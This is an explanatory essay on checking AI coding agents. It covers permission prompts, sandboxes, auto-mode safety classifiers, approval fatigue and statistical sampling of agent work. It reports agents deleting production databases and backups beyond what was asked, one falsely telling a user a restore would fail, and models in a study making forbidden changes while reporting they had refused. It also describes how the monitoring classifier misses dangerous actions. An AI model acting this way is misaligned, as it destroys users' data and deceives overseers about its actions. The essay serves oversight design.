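Anthropic grades real sessions on a scale that combines both properties. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database (the live one that customers depend on) scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Reading a file is harder to place because it changes nothing, but a password that the agent reads can end up on an outside service, and nobody can recall the copy.

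### The usual safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to restrict access, since an agent can't delete a database that its account can't reach. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted live data belonging to a customer, Jason Lemkin. The agent told him that a restore wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its tools for restoring data and added a planning-only mode.

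A sandbox is a closed-off area where the operating system limits what the agent can do. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to InfoQ (2026). The developer has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs, and some tasks require the network.

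Lists of allowed commands let the agent do things like run the project's tests without asking each time. These lists easily become too broad. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed any Python program. Such a rule allows nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files as easily as any other command can.

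The agent can also submit a plan before it changes anything. A plan for Task A might include the step "show the number of listed orders as the total", and a developer who remembers the company's rule could correct that step before the agent writes any code. During the work, a permission prompt shows the developer a single command to approve or reject.

Logs and rollback help after an agent has acted. A log records which commands ran, and rollback restores an earlier state, usually from version control or a backup. A backup is useful only if the agent can't delete it too. In the PocketOS incident, one call wiped both the live data and the backups because they were on the same storage volume, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

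### What people do with permission prompts

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

People could approve 97% of commands and still be checking them carefully. If 5 of every 1,000 are dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.5%. The 39% suggests that people read plans and compare them with what they wanted, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch, because a developer may reject a sound plan to get a different approach.

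Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action.

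The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to calculate how many both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were a poor independent check.

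Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start. Fatigue is still a likely explanation, because people also pay less attention to security warnings they see repeatedly.

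### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when customers let it run for longer, so it has an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully than someone paid to complete a session. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

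The company's comparison of real sessions is weaker. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had flagged, rating the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the system flags. Suppose 63 out of 10,000 sessions in each mode involved serious, unrequested harm. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto ones, perhaps because auto sessions run longer, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally harmful. Users also chose their own mode, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data.

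An independent experiment found people more alert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's requests, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Others saw only the 10 actions that a model passed on to them, including all seven, and blocked 53.9%.

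Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, although some of them were recruited later and not randomly assigned.

Yan's 59.6% and Anthropic's 13.6% measure different things. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, written in plain language that named the amount or recipient, and had just answered questions about similar actions. The results suggest that people can use prompts better when there are few of them and the consequences are easy to read. Neither experiment varied those features separately, so neither shows how much each one matters.

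A team can find out how well its own approvals work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long people take to approve proposals and how often they refuse or edit them. It also recommends planting proposals that look harmless but are materially wrong, and blocking them from taking effect if someone approves them.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of the classifier. The agent could read files and edit inside the project without it, because these actions don't normally do lasting damage. For most other actions, such as shell commands, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not their output or the agent's explanations, which could mislead a classifier just as they can mislead a code reviewer.

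A quick first pass then answered yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. A second pass reasoned through only the blocked actions and cut the share blocked to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share missed after the second pass could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%. The 52 cases also can't show whether people do better, since some were included because an employee had refused them.

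In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to it overwriting the code's shared history. People make similar mistakes about how far an instruction extends, so checking the danger again doesn't help unless someone also compares the action with what the user asked for.

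Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, wrote on his blog that asking people to approve actions every few steps clearly won't produce safe behaviour, but that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that can cause harm. If an agent proposed ten such commands and the classifier had an independent 11% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one got through would be 69%.

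Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its earlier post, it called the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checks every action carefully. Its testers approved most dangerous commands, but someone who sees two prompts a week may check each one more carefully than someone who has just approved fifty. Letting a classifier handle routine actions could leave people more attention for the rare important ones, although nobody appears to have tested this directly.

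### What developers report doing

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The developers were about as likely to report requiring approval before risky actions as comparing the code with its requirements.

| Check on the code | Share of developers | Safeguard on actions | Share of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare it with the requirements | 63% | Require approval or a warning before risky actions | 63% |
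| Inspect the changed lines | 56% | Restrict what the agent can access | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests | 38% | Require extra human review of high-risk changes | 50% |
| Ask another developer | 21% | Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |

People can approve a request without reading it. The survey covered seven types of action, including running destructive commands and changing production settings, and 64% of developers often approved at least one type without close review. The share for a single type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

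Developers who reviewed generated code carefully were hardly more careful about approving an agent's actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected the changed lines were less casual about approving some of the riskiest actions.

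Developers who knew of problems with agents weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment may not have fully captured heavy use, which could lead people both to hear of more incidents and to approve actions more freely.

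These answers are self-reported, and approving without close review can be reasonable when the agent is only rerunning the tests. The survey also didn't cover lists of allowed commands, which change what a developer is asked to approve. It is more worrying that only 20% keep or audit logs, because a team without a log may never learn what the agent did outside the code.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Respondents said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and to unexpected requests (63.6%). When an agent asked to delete something,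 another interviewee would ask it why and, if the deletion was justified, preferred to do it personally.

### Approving less and interrupting more

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving each action but keep supervising. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to about 9%. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between the user's messages.

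Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't show that the supervision works. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to continue, and they may have trusted it more from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

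Wu and colleagues found similar priorities. In their study, 65% of developers had interrupted an agent because it misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting works well for the first problem because an agent that has misread the rule about disputed orders may work for minutes before it finishes. It's nearly useless against a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

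On Anthropic's public API, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical, and they may come from more experienced users.

Since then, the product has changed more than people's habits could have. By November 12, 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

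### Does a familiar task make its actions safe?

An agent is more likely to write the right command for a familiar task, but the command may still be unsafe because the damage it can do depends on where it runs.

Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course provider DataTalks.Club, used Claude Code to manage servers with Terraform, a common tool for creating and removing them. Terraform lists everything it controls in a "state file", and the command `terraform destroy` removes what is on the list. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes letting the agent run this command because he believed it would remove some newly created duplicates. But the agent had unpacked an archive and replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database and servers.

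`terraform destroy` is an ordinary way to remove temporary servers, and a model has probably seen it many times in training, but it could not have learned from training which state file was in Grigorev's folder that day. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* reports that Grigorev had turned permission prompts off, so he wasn't asked to approve the command. A prompt might not have helped, because it would have shown the command he expected. Terraform can list what it is about to delete, and a developer who read that list would have had a better chance of noticing the live database.

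Wu and colleagues recommend that agents show such previews before asking for approval. They leave some questions for future studies, including whether previews lead to better decisions or only to more confidence.

The agent at PocketOS was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it deleted the company's database, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* reported that the agent, when asked afterwards, wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its earlier behaviour is just more generated text, so it's weak evidence of the cause. There is better evidence that the agent had a token that worked across environments.

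The same could happen in Task A. To test the new page, the agent empties the orders table and loads sample orders, a routine way to prepare a test. If the connection settings point to the live database by mistake, the agent deletes every real order. The test still passes because the table holds the expected sample orders, and the pull request looks normal. A permission prompt would show the same command for the live database as for a test database, unless it also named the database.

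The classifier could miss this too, at least in the version Anthropic described, because it did not receive the output of the agent's commands and so might not be able to identify the database named in the settings. An account that can't change the live database prevents the loss even if nobody is paying attention.

Task B is the reverse case. The agent will probably make more mistakes in the warehouse language than in Python, but if it works in a simulator with no connection to the real screens, its bad code can't send anyone in the warehouse to the wrong shelf.

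## How much checking does a task need?

Restricting an agent's access limits the damage it can do, but someone still has to decide how much time to spend checking its work. That depends on how often the agent is wrong, how many of its errors a check would find, and how much harm an undetected error would do. Teams rarely know these numbers precisely, but rough guesses are often enough to decide.

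### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

error rate × catch rate × loss from an escaped error > cost of the check

An escaped error is a faulty result that passes every check and goes into use. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent in Task A leaves the disputed orders out of the total 20% of the time, and that an escaped error costs the company $2,000 because its lawyers rely on the total. Writing a test with 10 disputed orders among 120 takes ten minutes, which costs $10 at $60 an hour for a developer's time. If the test catches 95% of wrong totals, it prevents an average loss of 0.20 × 0.95 × $2,000 = $380.

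Now suppose that 1% of changes still contain another error after testing, that each such error costs $500, and that half an hour of careful reading would find half of these errors. The reading costs $30 and prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.50 × $500 = $2.50, so the developer should write the test and skip the full reading.

A check breaks even when the error rate equals the check's cost divided by the product of its catch rate and the loss from an error. That rate is about 0.5% for the test and 12% for the reading. The test would be worth writing even if the guessed error rate of 20% were 30 times too high. The cost of a check should include the time people spend on its false alarms.

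*Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's blog, explains that W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on manufacturing quality, proposed nearly the same formula for factories in 1986. Deming divided the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts is above that figure, the factory should inspect every part, and otherwise none. The post finds the logic unimpeachable but notes that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation.

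Deming's rule also assumes a stable process, as Papadakis points out in a review of manufacturing examples. In several of them, the process never improved enough for the factory to stop inspecting every part. An agent's work is less stable than a production line because its developer can replace the model overnight and each task differs from the last.

AI models often pay for checks that aren't worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a partner before relying on it. Not testing was the cheapest choice in 32 of them. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 units for a test that reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. An agent that chooses its own checks may waste money in the same way, although the models in these scenarios were checking a partner's reliability, not their own work.

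### Combining checks

If two checks are independent, the share of all work that is faulty and gets past both is:

p × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)

Here p is the error rate, and c₁ and c₂ are the catch rates. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, automated tests catch 70% of the faults, and an AI reviewer catches 50%. The tests stop 70 faulty changes, the reviewer stops half of the remaining 30, and 15 get through.

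Two checks catch fewer faults between them when they tend to miss the same ones. The same AI reviewer might find 44 of the 70 faults that the tests had already caught and only 6 of the 30 they had missed. Its catch rate is still 50%, but 24 faulty changes get through. A team choosing an additional check should therefore ask how many faults the new check would find among those the current checks miss.

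Song's planted-error experiment measured this effect in one case. A fresh Claude session found 56 of 150 errors, and a GPT-5.4 review found 64. Together they found 85, whereas independent reviews would have found about 96.

Adding more reviewers helps up to a point. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested eleven AI set-ups, some of them the same model with different settings, on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best set-up found 71 errors and all eleven together found 93. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing any particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500, so together they would probably have found all 100. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a careful reader would expect, such as a statement that the study reported all its measures. Running the same model three times found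 no additional errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms and checked only some of the scoring by hand.

An agent that leaves out a requirement makes the same kind of error, and a reviewer who checks the work against a list of requirements is more likely to notice it. Waiting for better models may not help, because models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports this trend.

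A check that is worthwhile alone may not be worthwhile after another check. Suppose each faulty change in the invented example costs $1,000 and the AI review costs $20 per change. Without the tests, the review would prevent an average loss of 0.10 × 0.50 × $1,000 = $50 per change. After the tests, it would prevent only $15 if the two checks are independent and $6 if they share the blind spot, both less than the $20 it costs.

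Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive the same rule for additional checks from a mathematical model of agents that pass work to one another. Their model also shows why a long job needs checks along the way. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error and later steps build on the result. Without checks, 64% of jobs contain an error after 20 steps. If a check before each step catches and removes 80% of the errors inherited from earlier steps, the share settles at a much lower level:

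g ÷ (g + c − g × c) = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.80 − 0.04) ≈ 6%

Here g is the chance of a new error at each step and c is the catch rate. Even perfect checks before each step would leave a 5% chance of an error, because the last step is still unchecked. Anand and Singh tested their formulas mainly by simulating their own mathematical model, so the results don't show how real agents behave. Anand and Singh also assume that errors are independent, which may not hold for agents running on the same AI model.

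### What a passed test means

Passing the same test is stronger evidence of correct work on some tasks than on others. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a test passes all correct work and 20% of faulty work, and a team applies it to 1,000 familiar tasks and 1,000 unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before the test | 2% | 30% |
| Faulty results | 20 | 300 |
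| Faulty results that pass | 4 | 60 |
| Correct results that pass | 980 | 700 |
| Error rate among results that pass | 4 ÷ 984 ≈ 0.4% | 60 ÷ 760 ≈ 7.9% |

This is Bayes' rule again, which in this case takes the form:

P(faulty, given a pass) = p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

An unfamiliar task that has passed the test is still about four times as likely to be wrong as a familiar task that nobody has tested. The test would have to catch about 99% of faults to bring the error rate on unfamiliar tasks down to 0.4%. Three independent tests that each catch 80% would also be enough.

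The calculation assumes that the test catches the same share of faults in both groups. But many errors in an unfamiliar language crash the program, so tests catch them easily. Errors on familiar problems are more often misreadings of the request, and the test may be based on the same misreading. If the test caught only 20% of the faults in familiar tasks, the error rate among those that pass would be 1.6%, slightly lower than before testing.

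### Sampling the accepted work

A team can estimate its agent's error rate by closely checking a random sample of the work the team has already accepted. Factories have used a similar method, acceptance sampling, for decades. An inspector tests a random sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the result. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, the US military used the method for bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to use.

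Small samples give weak protection. Suppose a team accepts a week's changes whenever five chosen at random are all sound. A week with 1% of its changes faulty would pass 95% of the time, but one with 10% faulty would still pass 59% of the time. According to Baudin's blog, people often mistake the quality level printed on a sampling plan for a ceiling on defects, when it's only the level that the plan will nearly always accept.

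Sampling also removes few faults directly. If a team rechecks 5% of its accepted work, it can expect to find at most about 5% of the faults in that work. The sample is mainly useful for measuring how often faults get through and for showing when that rate changes.

Even if every item in the sample is sound, the true error rate might be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

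| Faultless samples | Error rate that the sample can rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | above about 10% |
| 100 | above about 3% |
| 299 | above 1% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives 299 as the number of clean samples needed to support a rate below 1% when testing AI models for harmful behaviour. If the sample contains one fault, the team needs 473 samples to support the same claim. The rule also assumes that the checker finds every fault. If the checker finds only half, 299 apparently clean samples support only an error rate below about 2%.

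### Why familiar and unfamiliar tasks need separate samples

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks in a quarter, with these invented error rates:

| | Tasks | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 950 | 2% | 19 |
| Unfamiliar | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.4% | 34 |

The unfamiliar tasks are 5% of the work but account for 44% of the errors, so a manager who looks only at the overall error rate of 3.4% would trust the unfamiliar work far too much. A random sample of 50 from all the tasks would contain two or three unfamiliar ones on average, and about 7% of the time it would contain none. Checking that sample would find fewer than two errors on average, whereas checking the 50 unfamiliar tasks would find 15.

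Industrial practice supports the separation. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, defines a batch as material collected under conditions considered uniform for sampling. For an agent, pagination in Python and pagination in a private warehouse language don't belong in the same batch, even though the request is the same.

Sampling alone will also never justify much trust in the small group. Even if all 50 unfamiliar tasks in a quarter turned out to be sound, the upper limit on the error rate would still be about 6%, so the team should keep checking all of them.

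### A complete procedure

The calculations lead to a procedure that a team can follow for each kind of task.

1. Classify the task by familiarity, by whether a program can check the result, and by what an unnoticed error could cost. The request may be familiar except for one detail, and that detail needs its own classification. When in doubt, choose the more cautious class.
2. Write down the acceptance criteria before the agent starts. Include at least one case where the usual answer would be wrong. Microsoft's guide recommends that every check produce a concrete result, such as a list on which an expert has confirmed or corrected each business rule, because "a domain expert reviews it" can otherwise end in "looks good to me".
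3. Limit the agent's access to what the task needs, and make sure that someone can undo whatever it is able to change.
4. Run the automated checks, cheapest first. Keep at least one that the agent can't edit.
5. Choose reviewers by comparing their cost with the errors that are likely to remain. A person who knows the company's rules should check the unusual requirements, and an AI reviewer can look for ordinary slips.
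6. Recheck a random sample of the accepted work, separately for each class of task.
7. Record every error, along with the check that found it and the checks that missed it. GitLab recommends asking whether the agent lacked information or was incapable of the work. A team can supply missing information at once, but if the agent isn't capable, a person should keep checking that kind of work until models improve.
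8. Change the level of checking as the record grows, and start again when the model or the kind of task changes.

Factories have formal rules for adjusting how much they inspect. In 1942, Harold Dodge, a pioneer of acceptance sampling, wrote that inspection should increase with the importance of what is being inspected and decrease as its past quality improves. The international standard ISO 2859-1 turns this into a schedule, which SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarises. Inspectors tighten their checks when two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, and return to normal after five consecutive batches pass. They may reduce inspection after a long good record, but must stop doing so if a single batch fails. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, they stop accepting the product until the supplier fixes the problem.

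A software team could adapt this by fully checking each of the first 60 tasks of a kind. If all 60 are sound, that supports an error rate below about 5%. The team could then check one task in four until it has about 300 sound results, and one in twenty after that. After any serious error, it would go back to fully checking every task. These thresholds are examples, and a team should set its own based on the loss an error would cause.

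The record applies only to a particular model on a particular kind of task. A new model may be better on average and still fail on something the old one did reliably. The software company Ona lets an agent approve low-risk changes, and Stark notes that swapping the AI model counts as a material change to the policy for those approvals. A team should treat new tools or instructions for the agent in much the same way.

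### Tasks A and B

The table applies the procedure to Task A, the orders page in Python, and Task B, the same rule in the company's warehouse language.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | High, except for the rule about disputed orders | Low for the language, high for pagination, low for the rule |
| Can a program check it? | Yes | Only if the company has a simulator for the screens |
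| Possible loss | A wrong number reaches the lawyers | Warehouse staff act on a wrong list or total |
| Acceptance criteria | With 120 orders, 10 in dispute: pages of 50, 50 and 10, and a total of 120 | The same |
| Access | A copy of the project and a test database | The simulator, with no connection to the real screens |
| Automated checks | Existing tests, plus a locked test of the criteria | The same criteria in the simulator, if there is one |
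| Human review | The total, and anything that changes outside the orders page | Every line without a simulator; mainly the rule with one |
| Afterwards | Add it to the sample of familiar tasks | Check every task until there is a long record |

The locked test provides most of the checking Task A needs because it covers the one place where the familiar answer is wrong. A developer should still compare the page's total with the old list, but an AI review is optional.

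For Task B, suppose that an engineer needs 15 minutes, at a cost of $15, to read the dozen lines, that reading catches 80% of errors, and that a faulty screen costs $400 in lost time. If the agent has no simulator and gets the code wrong 30% of the time, reading prevents an average loss of $96 and is clearly worthwhile. If the agent can test in a simulator and its error rate falls to 5%, reading prevents an average loss of $16, about what it costs. These figures are invented, but they show how much a simulator could change the value of reading the code.

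If the company gives the agent tested helper functions for the warehouse language, the team should start a new record, which will probably be better than the old one.

### How this compares with published practice

Several companies already review riskier changes more closely, but they judge risk more by the damage an error could do than by how likely the agent is to make one.

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a system at Vercel, a web hosting company, in which a language model labels each pull request high or low risk. Changes to payments, security or data integrity go to a person, while changes to styling, documentation or tests can merge without one. The team tuned the model to err towards the high-risk label, because an unnecessary review does less harm than putting risky code into production unreviewed. They introduced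 the system in stages, first labelling changes without acting on the labels, and agreed in advance to stop if reverts exceeded three times their normal rate.

In the trial, 671 low-risk changes skipped review and the team reverted none of them. Phamous and colleagues put the upper limit on the revert rate at 0.6%, close to the 0.45% from the 3 ÷ n rule. The fault rate could be higher, because a team reverts only the faults it notices. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 requests a week to just over 5, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. This suggests that people can review better when they have less to review, although Vercel has AI products to promote and the trial compared periods, not randomly chosen groups.

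A system like this might label Task A low risk because the task changes how a page displays a list. The classifier receives the changed lines, the title and the description, so it would have no information about the company's rule unless the description mentioned it.

Meta's system comes closer to using error rates. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that it had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Many of the changes come from agents working through stored prompts for particular jobs, such as removing unused code. The system keeps a separate record for each prompt. A prompt's changes can be merged without human review only if the prompt has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and has few reverts, few rejections by people and enough merged changes to judge. Each prompt also has daily limits, and some prompts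 may never skip review.

A statistical model then scores the risk of each change. The safest half of changes can skip human review if their prompt has an established record. For other prompts, only the safest fifth can. An AI reviewer also sends business logic changes that need human judgement to a person, and these should include Task A. Changes that went through this system were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and had production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Most of that difference could come from the system selecting low-risk changes.

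Keeping a record for each prompt serves much of the purpose of a familiarity estimate, because prompts for work that the agent does badly no longer qualify to skip review. This method works only for jobs that recur often. A company that does Task B once a month has to estimate familiarity in advance.

Guidance outside software follows a similar pattern. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a guide for academic researchers, suggests directly verifying the 20 to 30 percent of citations that carry the main argument of a literature review and spot-checking the rest. It advises always checking funding agencies' requirements at the source because they change from one cycle to the next, so the model is likely not to know the current ones.

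### Where the procedure can go wrong

A team doesn't know its error rates when it starts, but it can begin by checking everything to get its first estimates. For cases with a short record, Baudin's blog uses Laplace's rule of succession. If n results in a row have been sound, the estimated chance that the next one is sound is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which gives 50% with no record and about 92% after ten. The formula assumes that all error rates were equally likely beforehand, which is too pessimistic for most familiar work, but this caution does little harm at the start.

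A rough estimate of the error rate is usually enough to decide whether a check is worthwhile. The test in Task A was worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.5%. A better estimate changes the decision only when the rough one is near the break-even rate, as with reading Task B's code after simulation, and in that case the two choices are about equally good.

Rare, severe errors are a more serious problem, because a sample will usually miss them. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on 20 tasks in a simulated business system and checked for damage by comparing the database before and after each run. No combination of model and task in the main test did damage every time. Among the combinations in the development set that did damage at least once, a single run would have looked clean 80% of the time. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on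 one task, in 5 of 32 runs, by making a change without the board approval it needed. At that rate, a team would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. One family of models sometimes made the forbidden change while reporting that it had refused, so the team would have to check the database as well as the agent's report.

Ordinary sampling is of little use for much rarer errors. Kaur calculates that 520 clean trials barely distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, since the clean result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Tests that try to provoke the error are more informative. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a test provokes harm 90% of the time in an unsafe system and 10% of the time in a safe one, and a single clean run of it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean ordinary trials. A team worried about a deleted database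 should therefore restrict the agent's access and also test the agent in a copy of the system where the connection settings point to the wrong place.

The procedure also depends on judging correctly which tasks are familiar, and people can easily get this wrong. Suppose the team in the invented example files 20 of its 50 unfamiliar tasks as familiar. The familiar group then has 970 tasks and about 25 expected errors, so its error rate rises only from 2% to 2.6%. A random sample of 100 would contain two or three errors either way, so nobody would notice the mistake. Reading the errors is more useful than watching the rate. If several errors in the familiar group involve the same library or company rule, that work belongs in the unfamiliar group.
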